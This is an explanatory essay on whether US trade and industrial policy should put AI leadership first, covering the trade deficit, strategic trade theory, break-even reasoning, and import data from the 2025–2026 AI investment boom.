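# AI leadership as the goal of national trade and industrial policy

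## What trade and industrial policy aims at, and what AI leadership means

Trade policy is the rules and taxes a government applies to goods and services crossing its border. Industrial policy is government action to favour particular industries through subsidies, tariffs, purchasing, investment or permits. Governments have usually judged both by their effects on growth, jobs, wages, the trade balance and alliances. Some officials and writers now argue that a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) matters more than any of these. *AI-first policy* means trade and industrial policy that gives AI leadership priority when it conflicts with another goal.

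Such a conflict already shows up in US trade data. President Donald Trump wants the United States to shrink its trade deficit and win the AI race, but for now American firms buy much of their AI hardware abroad. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that goods imports hit a record $365.3 billion in October 2026, and that capital goods, which include computers and semiconductors, made up 64% of the month's increase. A trade analyst Osmonbekov interviewed attributed the rise in capital goods to AI infrastructure.

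### What the usual measures stand for

Most of the usual measures are proxies. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a period, is a proxy for living standards. Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a proxy for how far living standards can rise without longer hours. Job counts and wages are closer to what people care about, since GDP can grow while most households gain little. Supply security matters in disruptions that may never happen, such as a pandemic, a blockade or a foreign government stopping shipments. Officials often gauge it by the share of a critical good that comes from a single foreign supplier. Alliances, which have no agreed unit of measurement, are a proxy for the help a country can expect when it needs others to join an embargo or share a scarce input.

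The goals of trade and industrial policy conflict even without AI. William Reinsch is a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His paper *Measuring Trade Policy Success* names GDP growth, lower inflation and new jobs as the right macroeconomic goals, then adds resilient supply chains and domestic capacity in industries critical to national security. These last two protect against shocks, but he concedes that they cost money and make the economy less efficient.

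The trade balance is exports minus imports over a period, and a negative balance is a trade deficit. People disagree about what the balance is a proxy for. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told Congress in April 2025 that the deficit and manufacturing's share of GDP should both go "in the right direction". Reinsch thinks both are the wrong goals. Much of their disagreement depends on one piece of accounting.

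### Saving, investment and the deficit

Write $Y$ for GDP. A country's output goes to household consumption $C$, investment $I$, government purchases $G$ or exports $X$. Since $C$, $I$ and $G$ also include imported things, imports $M$ come off again:

$$Y = C + I + G + X - M$$

When a firm buys an imported server for $1 million, $I$ and $M$ each rise by $1 million, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP.

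Residents also receive income and transfers from abroad and pay some out. Call the net amount $F$. National saving $S$ is the income left over after household consumption and government purchases, $S = Y + F - C - G$. Substitute the first equation for $Y$ and rearrange:

$$S - I = (X - M) + F$$

The right-hand side is the *current account balance*, which is the trade balance in goods and services plus net income and transfers from abroad. A country that invests more than it saves runs a current account deficit equal to the difference, which foreigners cover by lending to the country or buying its assets. A persistent deficit therefore needs an equally persistent inflow of capital, as Dan Griswold and Andreas Freytag point out in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2024). For the United States, $F$ is small compared with the trade deficit, so the trade balance and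 the current account usually move together.

Suppose a country produces 100, saves 20 and invests 22, and $F$ is zero. It exports 10 and imports 12, so its deficit is 2. Its firms then import servers worth 3 to build data centres. Investment rises to 25, saving stays at 20, and the deficit grows to 5.

Suppose the government answers with a tariff on shoes that cuts imports from 15 to 14. If everyone already has a job, the workers who now make shoes must stop making something else. People also sell less of the country's currency to buy foreign goods, so the currency rises and exports fall, say from 10 to 9. The deficit has to stay at 5 because nobody has saved more or invested less.

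A tariff can shrink the trade deficit if it raises national saving or reduces investment. Saving might rise because the government saves the revenue, or because unemployed workers find jobs and save part of their pay. A tariff on servers might reduce investment by leading firms to build fewer data centres, in which case it would shrink the trade deficit by slowing the AI build-out.

The measured figures fit the identity loosely, because statisticians estimate saving, investment and trade from different data. Milesi-Ferretti (2026), in *The Return of Global Imbalances?*, gives these US averages, in percent of GDP (the subtraction is added here):

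| Period | National saving | Domestic investment | Saving minus investment | Current account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | 18.3 | 22.5 | −4.2 | −4.9 |
| 2007–2012 | 16.0 | 19.8 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 2013–2019 | 19.1 | 21.1 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| 2020–2024 | 17.4 | 21.6 | −4.2 | −3.5 |

Between the last two periods, investment rose by half a point while saving fell by 1.7 points. Private saving rose, so the fall came from government saving, which went from −2.2% of GDP to −5.6%.

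*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) estimates how much investment booms widen the deficit, using a statistical model fitted to US data from 1993 to 2019. It isolates *investment-specific* technology shocks, which are advances that firms can exploit only by buying new equipment. After a typical shock, investment rose by about 2% in the first year, and the current account deficit widened by about 0.2% of GDP for several quarters before gradually shrinking back. That is modest compared with the average deficit of 3% over those years. The three Federal Reserve economists suspect that AI's effect could be larger and last longer, because about 90% of high-tech equipment comes from abroad and technology firms plan to keep raising their spending. They are extrapolating, however, since their data end before the AI boom.

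*Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (Di Giovanni, 2026), a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues that the boom has barely changed the trade balance so far, despite the surge in hardware imports. EconoTimes' *New York Fed says AI boom has yet to widen US current account deficit* (2026) reports its figures. Total investment averaged 21.3% of GDP in the five years before the pandemic and 21.5% from 2023 to early 2026, as data centre construction rose while factory construction faded and other building stayed weak. In the imaginary country, investment would stay at 22, with more servers and fewer offices. Government borrowing accounts for about 1.75 points of the 2.4-point widening in the gap between saving and investment since late 2019.

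But this calculation compares the boom with the past rather than with a present without AI. If factory construction and housing would have slumped anyway, total investment would have been lower without the data centres, and so would the deficit.

### The dispute over the trade balance as a target

The Trump administration has called the trade deficit a national emergency, but economists cited in *Trump's tariffs were meant to shrink the trade deficit* (Rogelberg, 2026) see it as a sign of a resilient economy. The identity explains how the same number can support both readings. A deficit may mean that foreigners find the country a good place to invest, that its people and government save too little, or that its economy is growing fast. Reinsch considers two of these good news. He adds that the surest way to shrink the deficit is a recession, as in 2008–2009. Shrinking the deficit is therefore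 a poor policy goal, since a recession helps a government meet it.

The second objection is practical. Lincicome and Smitson (2026) argue in *Surprising (Almost) No One, the US Trade Deficit Is Back to Pre-Tariff Levels* that tariffs leave the trade balance fundamentally unchanged because they don't alter the saving and investment behind it. Cutting government borrowing works better. Econbrowser's *EconoFact* (2026) cites estimates for rich countries in which cutting the budget deficit by one percentage point reduces the current account deficit by only 0.35 to 0.40 points. A plausible reason for the smaller reduction is that households save less, and firms invest more, when the government borrows less.

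Balances with single countries are even worse targets. Customs officials generally assign the full value of a server to the country of final assembly, so a machine that Mexican workers assemble around Taiwanese chips adds its full value to the US deficit with Mexico. In CSIS's *Bilateral Trade Balances*, Scott Kennedy and Ryan Featherston note that the goods balance with China leaves out services, in which the United States runs a large surplus, and sales by companies operating in the other country. American-controlled companies in China sold $490.5 billion of goods and services there in 2022, while Chinese firms in the United States sold $78.6 billion. Kennedy and Featherston also count ten countries with which the United States has run a steady surplus, and it put tariffs on all of them.

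The best-developed defence of balanced trade comes from American Compass, a conservative think tank in Washington that favours industrial policy. It accepts that foreign investment offsets a trade deficit, but disputes that this is a good sign. In its view, a country with a lasting deficit pays for today's consumption by handing over assets that would produce income later. By mid-2025, foreigners owned $26 trillion more in US assets than Americans owned abroad. American Compass also calculates that only about 5% of foreign direct investment in 2024 went into new production in the United States, and that the rest bought existing firms.

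It argues that surplus countries such as China hold down their own people's consumption, sell the excess output abroad and put the proceeds into American assets. On this account, foreign saving *replaces* American saving, because factories close, incomes fall and the government borrows to support the people who lost work. $S - I$ is then negative because of decisions in Beijing. The accounting identity holds whatever the cause, so it can't be used to choose between explanations. Liang and Gallagher (2026), in *Global Imbalances Reconsidered*, also think the standard analysis misses the root cause, which they place in the international monetary and financial system.

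The worry about assets has some support. *Honey, Who Shrunk the U.S. Income Surplus?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that US income from foreign investments comfortably exceeded payments to foreign investors until recently, even though foreigners hold $69 trillion of US financial assets and Americans hold $41 trillion abroad. That surplus has since shrunk. But the $26 trillion overstates the borrowing. Milesi-Ferretti notes that US share prices have risen more than 400% since 2010, which raised the value of the shares foreigners hold. Americans, who own over 80% of US stocks, gained far more from the same rise.

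The claim that balancing trade would raise output and saving is weaker. It holds only if there are idle workers or large productivity gains, but Econbrowser describes an economy near full employment.

AI also gives reason to question American Compass's premise that the United States lacks profitable investments, not capital. American Compass grants that foreign money helped when the country was short of capital, as it was when building railways after the Civil War. Someone who puts AI first can reply that data centres now need foreign capital as the railways did. That reply works only if foreign money is paying for extra investment, and the New York Fed figures suggest that, so far, it has mostly covered government deficits.

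American Compass believes that innovation follows production, so it would deny that balanced trade and technological leadership conflict in the long run. It points to batteries, where the United States lost its lead after it stopped making consumer electronics. But Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, warned in a 2025 interview with Semafor that a White House preoccupied with the decline of manufacturing might be risking the country's high-tech future.

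### The tools

A *tariff* is a tax on imports. The importer pays it and usually passes on part of the cost. US presidents need legal authority to impose one, and two laws matter most for AI. *Section 232* of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on imports that the Commerce Department finds are a threat to national security. Trump used it in January 2026 to impose a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. *Section 301* of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the US Trade Representative judges unfair.

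*Export controls* ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. They reduce exports from the seller's country, at least at first. *Subsidies* are grants, tax credits, cheap loans or similar help that lower the cost of producing at home. Unless the government raises taxes or cuts other spending to pay for them, they reduce government saving, which pushes the current account towards deficit.

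### Four meanings of AI leadership

AI leadership means being ahead of rival countries in AI. Ahead in what? People use the phrase for at least four different things:

1. *The best models.* The leader is the country whose developers have the most capable frontier models, the strongest AI systems existing at the time.
2. *The most compute.* Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Even this is ambiguous, because an American company can own a data centre in the Gulf.
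3. *The largest share of world markets.* This can mean sales of chips, cloud services, models or applications, and a country may lead in one of these layers and trail in another.
4. *The widest use.* Here the leader is the country whose firms, agencies and households have put AI to work most thoroughly. It could do so with somebody else's models.

A policy can advance one of these and set back another. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival protects a lead in compute, but it also gives up sales and removes the strongest competitor from the home market of the rival's chipmakers. A government that keeps its companies' best models from foreign customers makes those models harder to copy, but gives the customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Releasing an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, spreads use quickly, but rivals can download it too and its developer may earn little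 from it.

A tariff on imported chips can reduce how much compute a company can buy. Suppose a company has $100 billion for data centres and would spend $60 billion of it on imported chips. A 25% tariff, passed on in full, raises the price of those data centres to $115 billion, so the company's budget buys about 87% as much compute. The tariff may still encourage domestic chip production, which helps supply security and perhaps, years later, market share.

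The meanings also differ in how much they harm the other goals. Fiori and colleagues contrast investment-specific shocks with *neutral* ones, which raise productivity across the economy without a rush to install new equipment. They link investment-specific shocks to the build-up of infrastructure and neutral shocks to the later spread of productivity gains, and find that neutral shocks cause no significant change in the external balance. If AI follows that pattern, the race for compute strains the trade balance, while wide use of AI has little effect on it.

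Leadership of any kind is also relative, unlike wealth, which two countries can gain at the same time. A measure that slows the leader can therefore still count as a success if it slows the rival more. Whether that is worth the lost growth depends on what the lead is for. If AI systems can build better AI systems (*recursive self-improvement*), a small lead in models and compute might grow into a lasting one. If the goal is higher productivity, a country can get much of it by using AI well, including AI it buys from abroad.

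## The argument for putting AI first

Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), lists three purposes for that dominance: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It doesn't rank dominance against jobs, the trade deficit or alliances. Getting from the order to an AI-first policy takes an argument with four premises:

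1. AI will determine which countries hold economic and military power.
2. An early lead in AI lasts or grows.
3. Trade and industrial policy can change which country leads.
4. The expected gain from leading exceeds what the country gives up in order to lead.

Trade and industrial policy should therefore put AI leadership first.

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has defended the military half of premise 1 by predicting that future armies will consist of drones and robots run by AI (quoted in *Behind the Curtain*, Axios). The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) defends the economic half, arguing that AI is a unique foundation of national power because every sector can use it, from finance to space operations. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, has supported premise 2, speaking of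 "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it builds decisively (*Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025).

The technology lawyer Preston Byrne comes closest to making the whole argument. He wrote *AI, not Tariffs, is the Future of U.S. Economic Dominance* (Adam Smith Institute) in April 2025, days after Trump suspended most of his "reciprocal" tariffs. Byrne expects AI to push labour costs in manufacturing close to zero within a few years. Asian factories would then lose their main advantage, and nobody would need tariffs to compete with them. He also expects the AI race to end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI that keeps improving itself and gives its owner an unbeatable economic lead. He states premise 4 in its strongest form, writing that "If we lose that race, nothing else matters." He argues that tariffs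 delay both developments by making chips more expensive and deterring investors. He would therefore abolish tariffs, import every available chip, and use subsidies and tax breaks to build up domestic chip production.

### What counts as winning

Sacks defines winning as an outcome where "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". The stack is everything needed to supply AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (Washington Examiner) reports that he told an event in Pittsburgh that the United States will have won if American companies have 80% of the world market in five years, and that something will have gone badly wrong if Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has 80% instead. Krishnan agrees that "the metric is market share" (*How the White House defines the AI race with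 China*, Axios, 2025).

Byrne is describing a race to build the best models, while the officials are describing a race for sales. The difference matters for premise 2 because the main argument that a lead compounds is about models that improve themselves. A country could build the first such model, keep it at home and sell almost nothing abroad. Or it could sell most of the world's AI chips while a rival uses them to train the best model.

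Market share also has some of the same faults as the trade balance, since both can improve for bad reasons. A recession improves the trade balance, and selling chips at a loss or to a rival's best laboratory improves market share. Market share is hard to measure, too. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens (small chunks of text) that each country's systems process, but nobody can easily do that for Chinese systems. The order describes dominance as a means to other things, so AI leadership, like the trade balance, is a proxy.

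### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who want AI to replace the trade deficit at the centre of policy often run three claims together:

- The trade balance is a poor target.
- AI leadership is the right replacement.
- The United States may sacrifice its alliances to get it.

Rejecting the trade balance as a target doesn't imply that AI leadership should replace it. The objections to that target would hold even if AI didn't exist. Reinsch rejects it too, but in favour of growth, jobs and supply security. The argument for AI leadership also needs the four premises.

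The second claim doesn't imply the third either. The third also requires showing that allies hold the leader back more than they help it stay ahead. *US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Can Shape the 21st Century Global Order*, a 2023 article in The Diplomat, accepts the second claim and rejects the third. It argues that access to the American market attracted partners during the Cold War, but that this offer is weaker now because China's economy is about 70% the size of America's and neither US party wants new trade agreements. It therefore recommends that the United States offer partners a share in the AI economy. Its proposals include aligning American AI rules with the European Union's and negotiating with India, South Korea and Vietnam over laws that keep data inside their borders.

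If winning means that the world uses American technology, sacrificing allies is close to self-defeating, because many of the customers are allies. Allies are also suppliers. As Axios points out, US export controls on chip technology work only if Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan agree to hurt their own companies' business in China, and Trump's tariffs gave them a reason to reconsider.

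Administration advisers reply that Trump will end up with a coalition of trading partners on better terms for America. They say every country needs AI and has to choose between American and Chinese systems. The strategy depends on allies putting up with a lot, and it gets riskier as Chinese systems improve.

In the 1980s the United States did the opposite and put its alliance with Japan ahead of its own industry. *Toward Globalization 2.0* (Atkinson and Ezell, 2025) describes how the State and Defense Departments resisted pressing Japan over its trade barriers because America needed bases there. By their figures, Japanese companies had taken 60% of the US chip market by 1984. Atkinson and Ezell think Washington valued the alliance too highly, but they still want free trade with allies today.

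### How a subsidy can win a market

A respectable theory supports Premise 3. Until about 1980, most trade economists assumed that industries have many competing firms, none of which earns more than a normal return. In such an industry, an export subsidy transfers money from taxpayers to foreign buyers through lower prices. In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, Brander and Spencer (1984) studied an industry with only two firms, where profits stay above normal, and showed that a government can raise national income by moving some of that profit from the foreign firm to the domestic one.

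This is *strategic trade theory*. "Strategic" here means that each firm's best decision depends on what the other does. The term does not refer to military importance, as *Strategic Trade Policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) explains.

They illustrate the theory with two aircraft makers that could each build a new plane, which they would sell only in other countries. A firm that has the market to itself earns 50. If both enter, each loses 5. In each cell, Boeing's profit comes first:

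| | Airbus enters | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing enters** | −5, −5 | 50, 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | 0, 50 | 0, 0 |

Whichever firm commits first keeps the other out. Now suppose European governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 6 if it enters:

| | Airbus enters | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing enters** | −5, 1 | 50, 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | 0, 56 | 0, 0 |

Airbus now gains by entering the market whether or not Boeing does. Boeing sees this and stays out. Airbus earns 56 and taxpayers pay 6, so Europe is 50 better off than if Boeing had taken the market. If each firm would otherwise have had an even chance of getting there first, Europe's expected gain from the subsidy is 25. But the government has to promise the subsidy before Boeing commits, and Boeing has to believe the promise.

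A small push at the right moment changes who gets the whole market. Premise 3 needs something like this to be true of AI.

Rivals can subsidise too, however. If the United States also promises 6, both firms enter, each makes 1 after its subsidy, and each country is down 5. Spencer and Brander then consider a market with room for two, in which each firm earns 25 without any help. A subsidy lets a firm take sales from its rival, but total output rises and the price falls. The payoffs to each country, after subtracting the cost of its subsidy and with the United States first, are:

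| | Europe subsidises | Europe does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US subsidises** | 10, 10 | 35, 5 |
| **US does not** | 5, 35 | 25, 25 |

Each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does. Both therefore subsidise and get 10, when they could have had 25 by agreeing not to, and foreign buyers benefit from the lower prices. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it is one reason governments sign trade agreements that limit subsidies.

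If a government's rival has already committed to a subsidy, the government should subsidise as well in the market with room for two, since 10 is better than 5, but stay out of the single-winner market, since 0 is better than −5. So if profit is all that matters, the case for subsidising against a committed rival is *weaker* when the winner takes everything.

Someone who puts AI first would answer that the payoff from losing the AI race is below 0, because the loser faces a rival with better weapons and a stronger economy. If the payoff from losing is below -5, matching the rival's subsidy makes sense again. But the argument then depends on premise 1, not on the theory of profits.

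Research subsidies are a closer match to AI than export subsidies are. In Spencer and Brander (1983), *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, a research subsidy works because the foreign firm expects a stronger competitor and cuts its own research. This is doubtful for AI, because a foreign government that also believes premise 1 won't let its companies cut back. Each government can do less to improve its chances of leading by spending more as the belief that AI decides who holds power spreads among governments.

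The theory's case for subsidies depends on how firms compete. If they set prices rather than quantities, the best policy is usually to tax exports, so a government has to know a great deal about an industry before it intervenes. Subsidies also cost more than their face value, because the taxes that pay for them discourage work and investment.

Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, concludes that free trade has gone from the best policy to a "reasonable rule of thumb". His second reason to favour some industries is that companies can't capture all the value of what they discover. Subsidising them gives a country an advantage when the knowledge spreads mainly to other firms at home, but foreigners benefit too when it spreads abroad. Open-weight models spread some AI knowledge abroad.

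### A break-even calculation

Premise 4 is a claim about expected value, so it helps to write down the quantities. Let $V$ be what a country gains by holding a decisive lead itself instead of a rival holding it. Let $q$ be the probability that a decisive lead exists to be won. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which an AI-first policy raises the country's chance of winning it, and let $C$ be the value of everything the policy gives up. Ignoring any other benefits, the policy is worth its cost when

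$$q \times \Delta \times V > C$$

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose $V$ is $10 trillion and the policy costs $500 billion in lost output, higher prices and damaged trade. If it raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, a decisive lead has to be at least 50% likely for the policy to break even, because 0.5 × 0.1 × $10 trillion = $500 billion. The table gives the break-even value of $q$ for other costs and effects:

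| Cost of the policy | Raises odds by 1 point | By 5 points | By 10 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| $500 billion | never | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| $1 trillion | never | never | 100% | 50% |

An ordinary, temporary lead is worth something too. If it is worth $1 trillion, the 50% in the middle row falls to about 44%.

Enormous stakes alone don't justify a policy. With a prize of $10 trillion, a $500 billion policy that moves the odds by one point is a waste of money even if a decisive lead is certain. $\Delta$ also depends on how the rival responds. If China's response cuts the effect from 10 points to 5, the policy breaks even only when a decisive lead is certain. Damage to alliances raises $C$ and, if allies stop buying American systems or enforcing export controls, also lowers $\Delta$.

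Byrne's "nothing else matters" amounts to making $V$ so large that any cost is acceptable. But with a $V$ that large, a policy that *lowers* the odds by one point is a disaster. The larger $V$ is, the more the argument depends on whether $\Delta$ is positive or negative, and people who all want America to lead disagree about that. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the conference where Krishnan spoke in September 2025 that selling American chips to China is self-defeating because it helps improve Chinese models. Krishnan thinks the sales help America by taking revenue from Huawei.

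### Does a lead compound?

Of the arguments for premise 2, recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one, would justify the largest sacrifices. Byrne cites *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, as showing that a six-month lead could be the difference between global leadership and "playing catch-up forever".

Fast progress alone doesn't give the leading country a lasting advantage. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. While capability doubles every six months, the follower has half the leader's capability. Then AI takes over the research, and capability doubles every month. The follower, still six months behind, falls to one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability. But if progress then levels off, the follower catches up six months later.

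A six-month lead can become overwhelming without becoming permanent. It becomes permanent only if the leader acts while it is ahead, for instance to gain a military advantage or cut the rival off from chips, or if the follower progresses more slowly, perhaps because it has less compute. A temporary lead might be enough for people who want time for safety work.

A lead in sales could last for more ordinary reasons. Revenue pays for the next generation of products, and programmers write software for the chips that most customers already own. Once a company has built its data centres around one maker's chips, switching to another's would be expensive. These reasons are probably weaker for models, since a customer can often switch models without replacing hardware.

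Competition among AI companies so far doesn't look winner-take-all. In August 2025 Sacks himself wrote that five major American companies were "vigorously competing on frontier models". *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios, 2025) argued that this made the fear of one model dominating all the others look far-fetched. A country with five close rivals can still have a durable national lead. But strong competition erodes the excess profits on which strategic trade theory depends, and the benefit goes to customers, including foreign ones.

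In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. According to *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026), Kimi K3 also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models, at roughly 40% lower cost, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Sacks called the result "concerning" and blamed American bans on new data centres and the push to make companies get federal approval before releasing models.

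If Sacks is right about the cause, Kimi K3 is evidence for premise 3, since policy would have changed the size of the lead. Whether or not he is right, it is evidence against premise 2, because Chinese developers should have fallen further behind if an early lead in models had been compounding. A lead that a rival can close this quickly is also worth less, so it justifies a smaller sacrifice of other goals.

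A defender of premise 2 can coherently argue that compounding begins only once AI does most of the research, and that followers can keep up by copying until then. But on this view, today's lead matters mainly because it affects who reaches that point first, and when the leaders are only months apart, a small accident could decide who does.

### Ding's evidence from earlier technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the race to invent is the wrong one for countries to focus on. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) disputes *leading-sector* theory, which holds that a country becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation" in a few new industries. The phrase is from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in *From laboratory to hegemony*, a review of the book published by the Foundation for American Innovation.

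Ding argues that countries rise by spreading *general-purpose technologies* through their whole economies. These are technologies, like electricity, that keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and combine well with other advances. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, go over his cases:

- Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because mechanisation spread across many industries. Mechanics' institutes, which held night lectures, helped train the engineers who spread it.
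- Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century. The United States pulled ahead anyway, because its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts so widely.
- Japan dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors in the 1980s. It never overtook the United States, where computers spread further and faster through the rest of the economy.

Japan is the most informative of the three cases because the two theories predict different outcomes there, and leading-sector theory's prediction was wrong. Ding argues that the winner in each case succeeded because it had a broad base of ordinary engineers who could put the technology to work. By that measure, he judged the United States better placed than China for AI.

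If Ding is right, premise 1 can be true while premise 2 is false of the best models. The leadership that matters would be in how widely a country uses AI. A government would care most about training people and getting cheap AI to small firms, even if some of that AI came from abroad. It would have little reason to accept large losses elsewhere for a few months' lead at the frontier.

Drezner agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he finds Ding's theory more useful for understanding the past than the future. Nobody has a reliable way to tell beforehand which technologies will prove general-purpose, and the benefits take decades to appear, which is further ahead than politicians plan.

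David Kang, another political scientist in the same exchange, argues more simply that Japan had too few people to catch up with America. China has four times America's population, so it could match the US economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan was a serious challenger. Japan's GDP reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65%. Japan came close, but this doesn't resolve Kang's point, since a country with about half of America's population needs twice the output per person to match its GDP.

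Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the objection that matters most for AI in one sentence of their review. They ask whether AI might differ from every earlier technology because it replaces workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. In Ding's history, the scarce resource is people who know how to apply the technology, and training them takes decades. If AI can do the engineering needed to apply it, a country can spread AI by using compute instead of training more people. The country with the most compute might then spread AI fastest, so the race for compute would also be the race to put AI to use.

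Ding's cases can't show whether AI could speed up its own development and adoption, because steam engines couldn't design better steam engines or install them in factories. The cases do show that technologies also spread slowly because firms have to reorganise around them and people who stand to lose from them resist. AI that did the work of engineers wouldn't remove those obstacles.

### Targeting advanced industries as a group

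The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also wants to keep China from becoming the dominant technological power but rejects relying on AI alone to do so. In its proposal, Atkinson and Ezell call for trade policy to favor advanced industries as a group, including semiconductors, aircraft and medicines, which need global sales to pay for research. They would trade freely with allies, pragmatically with most other countries and strategically with adversaries. They oppose both self-sufficiency and a complete break with China, and they would spend more on the workers and places that trade hurts.

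ITIF cares more about what the United States trades than about the size of its trade balance. In its 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. *Why US Trade Policy Needs to Prioritize Advanced Industries for Global Competitiveness* (ITIF) calculates that only $77.7 billion of this was for manufactured goods, with the rest for farm products, energy and services. Selling China more soybeans would reduce the deficit, but it wouldn't give American chipmakers more money to develop their next chips. In 2023, by ITIF's count, the United States sold China $68 billion of advanced products and $80 billion of everything else.

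One argument for supporting a broad range of industries is that it insures against AI mattering less, or later, than its enthusiasts expect. A country with strong aircraft, drug and machinery industries would still have them. ITIF also reports that China was already the leading producer in seven of ten strategically important industries by 2020. Atkinson and Ezell criticise people who dismiss concerns about a hollowed-out defence industry because "we have artificial intelligence".

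Byrne would say that leading in AI would help the other industries too, because AI-run factories would undercut foreign ones wherever their owners built them. If that happens within a few years, money spent protecting ten industries would do more good spent on AI alone. ITIF's side can reasonably answer that factories, suppliers and skilled workers take years to replace, and that a country needs factories for AI to run.

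A longer list also makes mistakes more likely. Under strategic trade theory, a government must understand each industry it helps, and every industry has a motive to claim that it is advanced. Ding's history is also a problem for ITIF, because a list of advanced industries closely resembles a list of leading sectors, and the United States overtook its rivals without leading in chemicals, which was one of those sectors.

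In the break-even calculation, ITIF's industries have a smaller $V$ but a higher $q$, since world markets for aircraft and medicines already exist, whereas a decisive lead in AI may not. Someone who thinks such a lead is 80% likely has good reason to prefer Byrne's plan, provided it would shift the odds, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely should probably prefer ITIF's.

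## The US economy during the AI investment boom

In 2025 and 2026 the United States followed half of Byrne's advice. The Trump administration imposed the highest tariffs in a century but taxed AI hardware lightly, and American technology companies bought it in enormous quantities. Those two years provide the best evidence so far of how the usual measures of trade policy move when a government favours AI investment. The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because the same period brought an immigration crackdown, heavy government borrowing and a conflict in the Middle East that cut the world's oil supply.

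### What counts as an AI import

Customs officials file every import under one of more than 18,000 ten-digit codes, none of which is for "AI". Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a large language model to sort the codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) defines AI-related products as those used to build and run AI infrastructure, including servers and the equipment that cools them.

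The model compared each code with descriptions from the standard US industry classification and rated its relevance to AI as high, medium or low. It rated 645 of 18,364 codes high (Horwich 2026, *Much more than microchips*). Computer hardware makes up about half of the trade under those 645 codes, and the rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear, cooling systems and refined copper.

A language model's ratings could be arbitrary, so Waugh reworded the prompt and tried a cruder method that didn't use a language model. Both checks gave similar results. Trade with Mexico offers some outside support for the ratings. According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), Waugh began the project because the president of the Minneapolis Fed kept asking why trade with Mexico hadn't fallen despite the tariffs. Imports from Mexico rose by more than 6% in 2025 while imports from Canada fell,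 although both countries faced the same tariff treatment. Mexico supplies about a quarter of AI-related imports, as much as Taiwan, because its factories make electrical, cooling and networking equipment as well as computers.

These are the main results, from Horwich's summary:

| | AI-related products | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in imports, 2023 to 2025 | 72.6% | 2.5% |
| Imports in January 2026, against the 2023 monthly average | +111% | −14% |
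| Effective tariff rate, end of 2025 | 4.5% | 12.1% |

AI-related products rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Their tariff rate is low mainly because 69% of them, by value, are on at least one list of exemptions.

Press reports disagree about the value of these imports. Horwich gives a total of $379 billion for 2025, while *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026) gives $265 billion. Neither figure can be total US goods imports for 2025, because figures in ST&R's *Trade Deficit Tumbles to 16-Year Low* imply goods imports of about $255 billion in October 2025 alone, or roughly $3 trillion a year. The larger figure is only about 12% of that.

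The figures are consistent if $379 billion is the total for 2023. Growth of 72.6% would take it to $654 billion in 2025. If AI-related imports had grown by only 2.5%, like other imports, they would have reached $388 billion. The difference is $266 billion, almost exactly Bove's $265 billion, so Bove's figure is almost certainly the *extra* imports that Waugh attributes to AI.

AI-related exports also grew faster than other exports, adding $71 billion. Subtracting that from $265 billion leaves $194 billion, about 16% of the 2025 goods deficit of $1.2 trillion. The widely quoted claim that the goods deficit would have been 16% smaller without AI comes from this calculation.

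### The deficit without the boom

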